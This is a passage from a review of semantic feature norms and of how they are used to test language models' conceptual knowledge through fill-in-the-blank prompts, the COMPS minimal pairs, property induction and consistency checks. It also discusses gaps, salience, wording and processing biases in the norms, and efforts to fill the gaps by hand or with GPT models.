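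A score of 0.85 means that the first guess was right for at least 70% of the concepts, because a concept scores at most 0.5 when the first guess is wrong. A model could score 0.23 by ranking the right word first for 23% of concepts and nowhere near the top for the rest, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that the right word was in the top five on average, as Weir and colleagues interpret it. Some of the errors were reasonable. RoBERTa-large answered *phone* when the target was *telephone*, and *cow* when it was *buffalo*, whose ten listed features fit a cow equally well.

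Features that many participants had listed helped the models identify concepts more than features that few had listed. Visual features helped less than functional or encyclopedic ones. Weir and colleagues connect this with earlier claims that text carries little perceptual knowledge, but also give a simpler explanation. The average perceptual feature in CSLB belongs to about six concepts and the average non-perceptual one to about three, so a perceptual clue leaves more candidates, which would probably make the concept harder for a person to guess too.

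### Asking a model to list features

Weir and colleagues then tried the reverse, asking the models to produce features as the CSLB participants had. They gave the models a concept and a linking word from the CSLB menu, such as *has*, and left the next word blank. They began the prompt with "Everyone knows that" to steer the models towards general truths. The table compares the answers for "a bear has".

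| CSLB participants | Number who listed it | RoBERTa-large | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 27 | teeth | 0.36 |
| claws | 15 | claws | 0.18 |
| teeth | 11 | eyes | 0.05 |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 0.03 |
| paws | 7 | horns | 0.02 |

Only *horns* is false. Bears do have eyes and ears, but people asked to describe a bear tend to mention what sets it apart from other animals. The model was only asked to continue a sentence, which also caused other errors. RoBERTa-large completed "an anchor has a" with *job* and *personality*, apparently because "anchor" can also mean a newsreader, and the smaller BERT produced "arrived" and "escaped" for what a motorcycle has.

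The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the words people had listed above all other words. RoBERTa-large scored 0.50 for what things are made of and 0.46 for what kind of thing they are, but only 0.19 for adjectives after *is*. Among the listed words, no model's probabilities closely followed production frequency, and the highest correlation for any type of prompt was 0.39. Removing "Everyone knows that" lowered RoBERTa-large's score on the *has* prompts by nearly 0.3, so a large part of that score depended on wording unrelated to the concepts.

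*COMPS* makes two objections to fill-in-the-blank tests. The blank holds only one word, which excludes features such as "lives in woods". And a sentence like "Ravens can ___" has many correct endings, so the result depends on which ones the researcher counts as correct.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, ran into both problems with the McRae norms. They took 509 nouns with at least one single-word adjective among their features and gave BERT prompts such as "most balloons are ___". With the best wording, the larger BERT had a listed adjective among its top ten words for 287 nouns, or 56%. Plural prompts worked better than singular ones, and with some singular prompts BERT did worse than choosing the words that most often come before the noun in text. For *mittens*, the norms list "knitted" and "colourful", so BERT's suggestions of *thick*,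 *white* and *red* counted as errors even though they are reasonable descriptions.

They also tested whether BERT's predictions reflect how widely a feature applies. An earlier project had asked three people to label each McRae concept-feature pair with *no*, *few*, *some*, *most* or *all*. Apidianaki and Garí Soler hid the first word of sentences such as "___ bananas are healthy", where *all* is the expected answer, and "___ apples are red", where the three people had answered *most*, *some* and *some*. The smaller BERT ranked *all* above *some* in 56% of the sentences where *all* was expected, but ranked *some* above *all* in only 34% of the sentences where *some* was expected. The larger BERT showed no clear pattern either. The rankings mostly followed word frequency in English, where *all* is more common than *some*.

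BERT's vectors nevertheless contained some of this information. A classifier trained on them could distinguish features that hold for nearly all members of a kind from those that don't. Its accuracy was 66% on adjectives it hadn't seen, compared with about 50% for guessing. Retraining BERT itself raised accuracy to 70%. These scores are modest, but they show that information missing from a model's fill-in-the-blank answers may still be present in the model.

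### Robins and penguins

*COMPS* avoids the blank by using minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect. "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" differ only in the bird, and a model passes if it finds *can fly* more probable after the robin:

$$\log p(\text{can fly} \mid \text{A robin}) > \log p(\text{can fly} \mid \text{A penguin})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "can fly" following the words after the bar. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would be less fair, because a model might give a higher probability to one sentence just because its animal is a more common word. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored "has hooves" at −3.83 after "A horse" and −4.96 after "A dog". The first score is higher, so GPT-J passed this test, which guessing would pass half the time.

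The dataset has 49,280 such pairs, covering 521 concepts and 3,645 features from an extended version of the CSLB norms. For each concept that has a feature, the researchers chose up to four concepts that lack it. For *zebra*, which has stripes, they chose *horse* as the closest in a tree of categories, *deer* as the closest by listed features, *giraffe* as the closest by GloVe word vectors, and *bat* at random.

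They tested 22 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models did well when the wrong concept was chosen at random, but their accuracy dropped by as much as 25 points when the wrong one resembled the right one. The highest score on any set of similar pairs was 76%, and the lowest on the random pairs was 71%. GPT-J, the strongest model overall, preferred the right concept to each of the four alternatives for 53% of the combinations of concept and feature, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

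Some of the drop may come from errors in the labels. For the hard pairs, the researchers chose the most similar concept that the data marked as lacking the feature. A very similar concept is also the most likely to have the feature without being marked for it, so any remaining errors of this kind would be mainly in the hard pairs.

Results by feature type resembled those from probes. The best accuracy against all four alternatives was 71% for taxonomic features, 57% for functional, 50% for visual, 48% for encyclopedic and 43% for other perceptual features. Visual features again scored slightly higher than encyclopedic ones, so the main difference was between taxonomic features (category names) and the other types.

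### Passing features to invented animals

A model could give "A robin can fly" the higher probability simply because its training text describes robins flying. To rule this out, *COMPS* introduces an animal with an invented name. The model should assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" after "A wug is a robin" than after "A wug is a penguin". Psychologists call this property inheritance, because the wug gets its features from the kind of animal it is.

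A harder version introduces two invented animals, a wug that is a robin and a dax that is a penguin, and compares "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly". The dax is a distractor and appears either before or after the wug.

| Animals in the test | Average accuracy of 22 models |
|---|---|
| Real animals only | 67.1% |
| One invented animal | 68.9% |
| Two, with the distractor first | 59.2% |
| Two, with the distractor last | 47.2% |

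Many of the models' correct answers about one invented animal did not come from consistent reasoning, although the models seemed to handle these questions well. When they had failed on a pair of real animals, they still got the same pair right 41% of the time with the invented animal. A model that rates penguins as likelier to fly than robins should also rate a wug that is a penguin as likelier to fly than a wug that is a robin.

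The last two rows suggest that the models use a shortcut, assigning the feature to whichever animal came last. A model that always did this would score 100% with the distractor first and 0% with it last. The two averages in the table have a mean of 53%, barely above chance, so much of the models' success in the easier order may come from this shortcut. The effect was strongest in the larger models that read from left to right. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance with the distractor last, even on pairs it had got right with real animals. On a smaller sample, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's strongest models at the time, scored about 91% with one invented animal but fell below chance when a distractor came last.

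The researchers did not run the test on people, and they leave open whether people would be distracted too. They also acknowledge that a model given no instructions or examples may not infer the task.

### Results from newer models

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, followed up on that last point. They gave the version with two invented animals to 12 open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, and put up to six solved examples before each test item. The models were mostly at chance without examples, but with examples and instructions, many did about as well on the invented animals as on the real ones. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers had posed the task.

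Examples can teach a shortcut, however. In one condition the right animal always came first in the examples, and in another it came last. Each model was then tested on items that followed this order and items that reversed it. The models mostly handled both kinds of item when judging a statement, but many used the shortcut when asked which of the two animals has, say, a flat tail. Mistral and Gemma 2 stayed well above chance, as did all four models that had been further trained to follow instructions. One of those four, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still tended to choose the animal mentioned first, even when the right animal came last in every example.

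*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent run of the basic test, with the pairs translated into 17 languages. It used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. As in 2022, the model scored high only on random pairs, such as a toaster and a wren for "is used for heating food". Scores dropped when the toaster was paired with a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle. Accuracy was also lower in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan.

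He and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on obvious cues instead of real conceptual reasoning. But people would probably also do worse on harder questions, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. Some of the pairs are also debatable, since a kettle can heat soup. More usefully, probes trained on the model's vectors for these sentences largely agreed with the sentence probabilities.

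*COMPS* has since also been used in research on models that learn from about as much language as a child hears. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists it among the tests for such models, and *Baby Scale* (2026) applies it to models trained on what individual children heard, keeping only the items whose words all occur in the children's data.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested stronger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on a related dataset called Leap-of-Thought. The dataset tests whether a model that labels "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" as true also labels "a blackbird has wings" as true. The models were tested after 593 of the 1,289 items (46%) were discarded as mislabelled or ambiguous, including one that marked "A flower is a plant" as never true. With that many faulty items, an unfiltered score would reveal little about a strong model.

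Scores on these tests come from models well behind the state of the art. The 2024 and 2025 runs of *COMPS* used models with at most 13 billion parameters. Scores rose when models were given a few solved examples, so the old failures may not persist in the strongest models of 2026. The drop on similar concepts has been more persistent, appearing in models from BERT to Llama 3.1.

### How a new feature spreads

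Through inheritance, a kind's features are applied to its members. People also generalise features from one kind to another. People told that robins have sesamoid bones are more confident that sparrows have them than that whales do. This is called property induction, and it reveals which things a person, or a model, treats as alike.

In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (2022), Misra, Rayz and Ettinger first trained the related models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to classify sentences built from the extended CSLB norms as true or false. On features that had not appeared in this training, the models reached F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 by chance. They then trained each model on a new fact, such as "robins can dax", and measured the probability it assigned to the same claim about other animals.

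All three models extended the new feature more readily to animals of the same category than to others, even when the others had similar vectors. Animals of one category share many features, so that overlap could have explained the result. Misra and colleagues therefore looked at six animals, including the dolphin, the whale and the snail, whose features overlap more with another category than with their own. A dolphin's features are closer to those of fish, but the models still extended its new feature more to mammals. The first stage of training could have encouraged this, because it included category statements such as "a dog is a canine".

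Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, removed that complication. They invented eight things with made-up names and features, arranged in a tree of categories so that things on the same branch shared more features. They never named the categories. They mixed sentences about these things into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, at about 2 to 4% of the text. One thing also had an extra feature that its closest relative was never said to have.

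The models nevertheless came to assign that feature a higher probability for the relative than features belonging to things on other branches. When the researchers removed the shared features, the difference disappeared. In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, grouping the eight things by the similarity of their vectors reproduced the whole tree. This supports the idea that a category can emerge from a bundle of shared features. Rubinstein and colleagues used the same idea to explain why category names are so easy to probe.

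Larger models showed a weaker preference for relatives. With the same training text, the preference was strongest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and in the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to group things, and they found that larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. But the experiment used only eight invented things, and models trained on more ordinary text beforehand generalised better, so the result doesn't imply that large models are worse at generalising about real animals.

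### Do a model's answers agree with one another?

If a model has a stable concept of a turtle, its answers to different questions about turtles should be consistent. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks: listing features and then judging which features apply to which things, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

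They built a map from each task, placing similar things close together. They then measured how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The agreement between people is striking because Dutch speakers in Belgium provided the features in the 2000s, while Americans made the choices and ratings in English some twenty years later. GPT-3's maps agreed less well with one another, although a single model produced all of them. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

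The ratings seem to be the main problem. GPT-3's map from features accounted for 89% of the variation in people's map from features, while its map from ratings accounted for only 32%. A model that answers sensibly when asked whether alligators are cold-blooded may be bad at rating how similar an alligator is to a toad. The choice of concepts also inflates the human figures, because any two maps that separate the tools from the reptiles will agree fairly well, however they arrange the items within each group.

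Later work has not repeated this comparison on the same terms, but Xu and colleagues found that a single set of vectors from Llama-3-70B predicted both people's similarity ratings and the categories of objects better than word embeddings did. That suggests a more stable structure inside the model than GPT-3's answers revealed, though the evidence comes from a different model and from vectors instead of answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) raises the possibility that models and people also use different criteria for similarity. In a few examples, people matched *cat* with *meow*, which is associated with it, while models matched it with *rat*, which belongs to the same category.

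## What do the norms leave out or distort?

A blank cell in the concept-feature matrix can mean either that the feature is false of the concept or that it is true but too few people wrote it down. Many of the tests described so far treat every blank as "false". The norms also depend on what people find worth saying, which words they have for it, which concepts the compilers chose, who took part and how the editors tidied up the answers.

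### Missing features

The best-known gap concerns breathing. According to *COMPS*, the CSLB participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the dataset, although all 152 can. (The same three researchers had reported the problem earlier, and there Misra and colleagues gave the figure of 6 in 152 for "has a mouth". Either both features had six animals or one of the papers named the wrong feature, but the problem is the same.)

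Suppose that a network represents breathing perfectly, and that a probe says yes to all 152 animals and no to everything else. Against the CSLB labels, only six of its yeses count as correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{152} \approx 0.04, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{6} = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.04 \times 1}{0.04 + 1} \approx 0.08$$

A probe that picked out just those six animals would score 1, although it would be wrong about the other 146.

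Less extreme gaps also matter. If the norms list a feature for a share $r$ of the concepts that have it, and for no others, a perfect detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of $r$, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the norms omit one in five true cases, a perfect detector scores 0.89. If they omit half, it scores 0.67, and if they omit 70%, it scores 0.46, which is about what GPT-2's probes averaged on the CSLB norms. Nobody knows what share of true cases is missing, and GPT-2's probes certainly make mistakes of their own, but a model that scores 0.46 on uncorrected norms could represent the features much better than its score suggests.

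Missing labels also distort a probe's training. A probe for breathing has to separate the six animals labeled as breathing from 146 that aren't, and since they all breathe, it can only separate them by something else that the six have in common. Lucy and Gauthier's minimum of five concepts per feature doesn't prevent this, because six concepts meet it.

Some errors in the norms raise the network's score instead. If nobody wrote that a horse has a mouth, a probe that wrongly denies it is not penalised. Misra and colleagues therefore warn that earlier studies may have wrongly rewarded models as well as wrongly penalised them.

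It is harder to say how common the gaps are. Oneata and colleagues note that in the McRae norms a tiger has teeth but a cat does not. When they had GPT-4o judge every pair of concept and feature, the number of concepts that taste good rose from 28 to 335. Part of that increase comes from using 3.4 times as many concepts (1,854 instead of 541). A twelvefold rise still suggests that people had left out many tasty things, unless the larger set has a much bigger share of foods. "Lays eggs" rose from 39 concepts to 83, and "is dangerous" from 121 to 299. Both grew proportionally less than the number of concepts, so these two increases alone are not evidence of gaps.

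*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, "has a long neck", which most people list for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When asked directly, most also agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks. In the lists the researchers collected, 78% of the features were listed for only one concept. That figure is probably high even for norms, because the researchers kept features that only one person had written and had few people describe each concept. The 50 participants described at most 75 words each, so each concept had at most five people on average.

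For some of the blanks in the norms, it is unclear whether the feature applies. Suresh and colleagues also had at least five people judge each of 10,545 concept-feature pairs, and the judges disagreed on about 40% of them. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness, as with any quick online task, but some questions are hard to decide, such as whether an alligator has ears.

### Salience

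Feature norms favour features that distinguish a concept from others. People who describe a cow are likely to write that it goes "moo" and unlikely to write that it has a heart, as hundreds of other animals do. McRae's team knew about this bias and offered two explanations, which Kremer and Baroni summarise. Participants may assume that the task is to tell the concept apart from others, or the distinguishing features may really be what stands out to them.

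McRae's team considered the bias a strength. They argued that very general features help little when people identify objects or when they understand and produce language. For example, knowing that an animal has a heart doesn't help someone tell whether it is a cow or a horse.

This is a good defence of the norms as data about people, who do seem to rely on some features more than others. But it does little to justify treating them as a record of which features are true of a concept, because they leave out features too obvious to mention as well as false ones.

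Distinctiveness can't fully explain which features people list, though. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* points out that people often recall that scissors cut things but tend not to mention their handles. Knives and saws cut too, so cutting doesn't single out scissors. The paper proposes that people first recall features with a privileged link to the kind of thing. One can detect this link by asking whether a sentence such as "all normal scissors cut" sounds right.

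Salience can also put features into the norms that are seldom true. *Concept(s) of Health* uses the wolf to distinguish three kinds of feature. Every wolf is a mammal. Most wolves hunt in packs, but some live alone, at least for a time. Wolves rarely attack people, but the attacks make such an impression that "dangerous for humans" comes to mind easily. If enough participants listed all three features, a yes/no matrix would record them identically. Apidianaki and Garí Soler give the example of a guitar, which is always a musical instrument but only sometimes electric.

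A probe for "is dangerous" is partly a probe for a reputation for being dangerous. That is fine for comparing a network's concepts with people's, since the reputation is part of the human concept, but misleading for testing whether the network represents the facts correctly.

Salience may also favour some networks over others. Writers skip the obvious just as participants do, so a network trained on text may encode little about a horse's mouth, which the norms also omit. Its probe would then match the faulty label that a horse has no mouth. An image encoder is trained on pictures in which the mouth is visible whether or not anyone would mention it, so its probe is more likely to predict a mouth and be marked wrong. Comparisons of text and image networks on uncorrected norms could therefore favour text, although the size of the effect is unknown.

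### Wording

Participants can only list features they can put into words. Kremer and Baroni give the example of animal movement. People can recognise many animals by the way they move, but they find the movement hard to describe, apart from a few simple cases such as "a frog jumps", so they leave it out. Norms are therefore unlikely to include the difference between a cat's walk and a dog's.

This bias removes whole columns from the matrix, so the missing features have no probe at all, whereas a missing label gives an existing probe the wrong score. If a model trained on video encoded exactly how each animal walks, no test based on the norms would detect it.

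Missing features can also distort explanations. If part of a vector represents a way of walking that the norms don't list, a map from vectors to listed features has to express it through correlated features, perhaps "has 4 legs" or "is a mammal". The resulting explanation looks sensible, so readers can't tell from it that the right feature was unavailable.

Wording also affects tests of how much networks learn about the senses from text. The perceptual features in the norms are those with common names, such as "is red" or "is juicy", which writers can mention most easily. Tests based on the norms therefore leave out the perceptual knowledge that is hardest to put into words, where a network trained on text would probably do worst. If anything, a good score on the norms' perceptual features overstates how much a network can learn about the senses from text.

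### Choice of concepts

The McRae and CSLB norms cover only names of concrete objects, so a network could do well on both and still represent words such as *promise*, *borrow* or *unfair* poorly. The Buchanan norms include abstract words and verbs, but Chronis and colleagues describe their coverage as still somewhat ad hoc, which is unsurprising because they combine several older collections.

The selection, which the compilers made before participants wrote any responses, also affects which features of objects can be tested. *Dandelion* is the only flower in the McRae set, so "is a flower" has a single positive example there. Both of the large probing studies required at least five and would have dropped the feature. The CSLB team added enough flowers to meet that minimum.

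Derby and colleagues note that the available features depend on which concepts participants saw. If the compilers include no musical instruments, nobody writes "has strings", and the vocabulary lacks that feature for every other concept too.

The selection of concepts can also affect whether a probe can separate a feature from its category. Suresh and colleagues observe that early norms often left out typical birds such as robins and sparrows in favour of atypical ones that are easier to name, such as penguins and ostriches. This made the birds in those datasets less representative but more useful for probing, because penguins and ostriches can reveal that a probe for "flies" only detects birds.

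The features people list also depend on how general the concept is. Tversky and Hemenway asked people to list attributes of things at different levels of generality. People listed many parts for everyday categories, such as tables or birds, but rarely listed parts for more general ones. For more specific kinds, they listed fewer parts than at the everyday level, although they judged more parts to be true. A robin has every part that birds in general have, so if its list has fewer parts, people left some out. If a dataset mixes these two levels, a probe for "has wings" may be trained on labels that mark *bird* as having wings but not some specific birds.

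### Participants and languages

All 123 CSLB participants were right-handed native speakers of British English, aged 18 to 40, from the volunteer pool of one Cambridge laboratory. Handedness probably has little effect on which features people list, but age and country are more likely to matter. Devereux and colleagues dropped about one in eleven of the McRae concepts because those concepts did not suit British participants.

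Kremer and Baroni tried to isolate the effect of language. They collected norms in Bolzano, in northern Italy, where German and Italian speakers live under similar conditions but attend separate schools. The participants were 73 German speakers and 69 Italian speakers aged 15 to 19. They imagined explaining each word to aliens who knew every other word of the language. The 50 concepts came from ten classes, such as birds, fruit, vehicles and body parts. Each student described 25 of them, with one minute for each.

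German and Italian speakers listed many of the same features. At least ten German speakers gave the same feature for the same concept in 187 cases, and at least ten Italian speakers did so in 196. The two groups shared 117 of these concept-feature pairs, or about 60% of each group's total. Kremer and Baroni also compared the groups on ten summary measures, including the number of features per concept, feature distinctiveness and the similarity between concepts, and found no significant differences. They conclude that the task mostly draws on knowledge that doesn't depend on language.

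It is unclear how much of the other 40% is due to language. A feature that eleven German speakers and nine Italian speakers wrote counts as a difference, and two groups of German speakers would also have disagreed on some pairs, but the study didn't compare two such groups. The German and Italian speakers also lived in the same city, so the study can't show how much the norms would change between distant cultures.

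Some differences do come from the languages. Italian speakers named categories more often, partly because they used three very general words that the German speakers never used: "object" (72 times), "construction" (36) and "structure" (16). Kremer and Baroni explain that the Italian *oggetto* is more concrete than the German *Objekt*, which is very abstract, and suits written definitions better than *Sache*, which is colloquial. The German speakers mentioned locations more often, but the reason is unclear.

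Languages also divide up features differently. For webbed feet, Italian speakers write *piedi palmati*, which names the feet, while German speakers write *Schwimmhäute*, literally "swimming skins", which names only the skin between the toes. The researchers didn't try to merge such cases. One person coded all the German answers and another all the Italian ones, which may partly explain why the German data has 2,513 different features and the Italian only 1,243.

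The English norms have fewer categories and more parts than the German and Italian norms. Kremer and Baroni suspect that this is due to how long participants spent on each word rather than the language they spoke. McRae's participants had no time limit and spent around two minutes on each word, twice as long as the students in Bolzano. A thing usually belongs to only one or two obvious categories but has many parts, so extra time mainly adds parts.

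The Dutch norms agreed closely with Americans' similarity choices in the GPT-3 study, which also suggests that much carries over between countries. Suresh and colleagues report that 1,003 people listed the features, and four raters then checked every feature against every concept. This checking removed the differences that arise when people in one country happen to mention a feature that people in another leave out.

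This matters for translated tests, such as the 17-language version of *COMPS*. The facts mostly remain true in translation, because a toaster heats food whatever people call it, but speakers of different languages may find different facts worth mentioning and divide them into features differently.

### Processing

After participants finish listing features, editors change the labels again by deciding which phrases to merge. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a coconut, which some people call hairy and others furry. If three people write "is hairy" and two write "is furry", neither feature reaches McRae's cutoff of five. If an editor merges the two, the combined feature reaches the cutoff, and the coconut shares it with both apes and rabbits. Suresh and colleagues kept *hairy* and *furry* apart and merged only phrases with almost identical meanings. Merging the two would have been equally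 defensible and would have produced different labels.

The Buchanan norms split features into single words, which can be too broad to test. "Found in kitchens" becomes *found* and *kitchen*, and a probe for *found* would have to group ovens, sharks and library books together because all of them are found somewhere.

Cutoffs make some labels depend on chance. Suppose one person in six would mention a given feature of a concept. With 30 participants, the expected count is five, exactly McRae's cutoff. If people answer independently, the feature has about a 58% chance of reaching the cutoff, and repeating the collection with 30 new people would change the label almost half the time. A feature that one person in ten would mention has about an 18% chance of reaching a cutoff of five, but an 82% chance of reaching the CSLB cutoff of two. Labels that depend this heavily on chance or the choice of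 cutoff count as much in a probe's score as the label for a turtle's shell.

Differences in procedure also affect how many features are recorded for each concept. Antal and de Almeida compared their norms for 260 pictured objects with other datasets. Their number of features per concept correlated at only 0.28 with the McRae norms and 0.29 with CSLB. The correlation was 0.01 with the norms from *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, which also used pictures. Those norms averaged 6.7 features per concept, against 13.8 in Antal and de Almeida's. Antal and de Almeida attribute the shortfall to the colour and background of the pictures, which may have drawn attention to details. A simpler explanation is that the study made each participant enter exactly five features. In either case, a concept isn't necessarily richer than another because it has more features in a single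 dataset.

The editors assign feature types last, and the two main datasets differ in ways that are directly relevant to earlier results. Lucy and Gauthier found that McRae's scheme classifies features about swimming, flying and eating as perceptual, while CSLB classifies many of them as functional. "Is for football" is functional in CSLB, but the nearest McRae feature, "associated with football games", is encyclopedic. Some features, such as "has a steering wheel", could reasonably be both perceptual and functional.

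Lucy and Gauthier formed their hypothesis about perceptual features on the McRae norms but tested it on CSLB, which moves swimming and flying from the perceptual group to the functional one. The change probably favoured the hypothesis, because Oneata and colleagues, who used McRae's types, found visible motion among the easiest kinds of feature to read from networks. It can't have a large effect on every network, since GPT-2 scored equally well on visual and functional features under the CSLB scheme. But researchers should check a difference of a few points between two types of feature under both schemes before explaining it.

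### Features without relations

A more basic objection is that even a complete and accurate list would leave out how the features fit together. A bicycle has wheels, pedals, a chain and handlebars, and so does a box of loose bicycle parts. The list leaves out how the parts are arranged, and that the pedals turn the chain and the chain turns the wheel. Similarly, the matrix can show that wings and flying tend to occur in the same rows, but not that birds use their wings to fly.

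This matters because people seem to use such knowledge when they decide what something is. Hampton et al. cite work suggesting that an object may count as a chair because its designer intended it as one, and that a creature may count as a tiger because something inside its cells makes it look and behave like a tiger. They consider the evidence for these deeper causes strong, but they also cite studies in which appearance still influenced people's judgements of both artifacts and living things. So the objection makes listed features an incomplete guide to how people categorise, but not an irrelevant one.

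*Toward a brain based componential semantic representation*, the paper behind Binder's ratings, makes the related objection that such features are themselves complex concepts. For example, "has a beak" explains *duck* in terms of *beak* but leaves open what *beak* consists of.

Because the norms leave out relations between features, good scores on every probe don't show that a network represents those relations. Researchers train each probe separately, so a network could pass the probes for wings, feathers and flying on every bird in the dataset without representing any connection between them. To test for a connection, a researcher would have to change one feature, either inside the network or in the question put to it, and see whether the others change as they should.

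Defenders of the norms reply that nobody meant the lists to define concepts. *Salient semantics* treats listing as a way to find a concept's salient features. It contrasts this with how philosophers mostly look for necessary features, which is to consider particular cases and ask whether the concept applies. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers from several fields, similarly treats a collection of features as an approximation of a concept, in contrast to the classical view that the right list would define it completely. Of those consulted, 98% endorsed the glossary's entry on semantic features.

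Kremer and Baroni describe an account by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that makes the same reply more concrete. On this account, a participant who reads *bicycle* imagines a whole bicycle and then describes parts of what they imagined. The relations are present in the imagined bicycle, and the list is a sample from it on one occasion.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that the norms are a bad theory of concepts, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use them as labels for a probe. If 23 of 30 people write that a turtle has a shell, that is strong evidence that people know turtles have shells. But the fact that nobody writes that a turtle breathes is hardly any evidence that it doesn't. This is a problem because probing requires reliable negative examples as much as positive ones.

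## Can people or language models fill the gaps?

The obvious way to fill in missing features is dense annotation, in which someone judges every pair of concept and feature. A "no" in the matrix then means that someone considered the pair. The McRae matrix alone has more than 1.3 million cells, so researchers have corrected only part of a dataset, shortened the list of features, or given the work to a language model.

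### Repairs by hand

After noticing how few animals in the CSLB norms were listed as having mouths, Misra and colleagues extended the norms by hand. Their version covers 521 concepts from 23 categories and 3,735 features, with 23,107 pairs marked as true, or about 44 features per concept. (*COMPS*, which uses the same data under the name XCSLB, gives 3,645 features.) Every animal is now marked as able to breathe. But the matrix has nearly two million cells, far too many for a small team to consider one at a time. Correction by hand works best for gaps that are easy to spot, such as breathing, and is likely to miss less obvious ones, such as the cello's long neck.

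Forbes and colleagues made the problem smaller by using only 50 features, including seven new ones such as "man-made" and "squishy", and 514 objects, after merging similar ones such as the many species of bird. Three crowd workers judged each of the 25,700 object-feature pairs, and the researchers kept labels on which at least two workers agreed. If the workers could only answer yes or no, at least two always agreed, so the rule was a majority vote.

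In the resulting dataset, the median feature is true of 60 objects, whereas the average McRae feature belongs to fewer than three concepts. Part of that difference comes from choosing common features for the dataset. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, even though every pair was judged. An expert who answered 50 of the test questions had a lower pooled F1 score against the crowd's labels than BERT did, possibly because BERT was trained on the crowd's answers and reproduced patterns in them.

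People have done this on a larger scale for the Dutch norms, but only within broad domains such as animals, so the judges never considered whether a swan and a cello both have necks. Having people judge pairs across all domains is expensive. Suresh and colleagues paid crowd workers $1.40 for about 110 judgements, or 1.3 cents each. At that rate, five judgements on each of the 6.4 million pairs in their full matrix would have cost about $410,000. Oneata and colleagues paid $127.64 for GPT-4o to judge 515,000 pairs, roughly a fiftieth of the price per judgement.

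### Feature lists from GPT-3

*Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022) was the first large attempt to have a language model do the feature-listing task in place of human participants. Hansen and Hebart had OpenAI's GPT-3 list features for all 1,854 objects in THINGS. They gave the model three worked examples, each pairing a question such as "What are the properties of a chair?" with an answer from the McRae norms. Then they asked about a new object, saved the answer and removed it from the prompt before asking about the next one. They repeated the procedure 30 times with different examples, so the number of runs that produced a feature could stand in for production frequency.

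Software, rather than human editors, then removed words like *usually*, split "is a big tree" into "is a tree" and "is big", and merged synonyms using WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. A final cutoff removed features that appeared in few runs. This left 11,683 different features, with about 67 per object, compared with 13 per object in the McRae norms and 36 in CSLB.

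Hansen and Hebart evaluated the lists by measuring how similar two objects' features were and comparing the result with people's judgements. The table gives the correlations.

| Human judgements | McRae | CSLB | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of 55 word pairs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Similarity of 26 word pairs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of 317 THINGS objects | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

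GPT-3's lists explained people's judgements about as well as CSLB's did, and the two largely explained the same part of the variation. GPT-3's lists also separated categories such as birds, fruit and vehicles at least as clearly as the human lists, except for clothing. Land animals were grouped slightly differently, with farm animals clustering together in GPT-3's lists and dangerous animals in CSLB's.

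These tests are too coarse to validate individual features, though. The cutoff removed more than 80% of the 63,467 distinct features and about a third of all entries, yet the scores did not change, so they would not reveal a few thousand false entries either. Hansen and Hebart saw no obvious errors in the features they inspected, but they did not have people check whether the features were true. They also warn that GPT-3 may have imitated the three examples it was given instead of drawing on its wider knowledge.

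Nor do longer lists solve the problem of blanks. A feature that GPT-3 didn't mention may still be true, just as with people.

### Asking a model about every pair

Oneata and colleagues went back to collecting judgments. They dropped the rare McRae features and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278 features. They then asked GPT-4o whether each feature was "a common trait" of each THINGS object, with a short definition to distinguish, for example, the two kinds of bat. They used the resulting dataset, McRae×THINGS, to compare text and image networks.

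As a check, they took ten features, one of each type, and looked up the objects for which McRae's participants had listed them. GPT-4o agreed in 94 to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that the new labels seldom omit a feature that people had listed, but the check can't detect false additions, because a model that answered yes to everything would score 100%. For "tastes good", for example, the check leaves out the 300 or so concepts that GPT-4o added. The paper reports no corresponding check of such additions.

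GPT-4o may also have seen the McRae norms during training, since they have been public since 2005. If so, it agrees with them partly because it memorized them, and it could be less accurate on the pairs that nobody had labelled.

### NOVA

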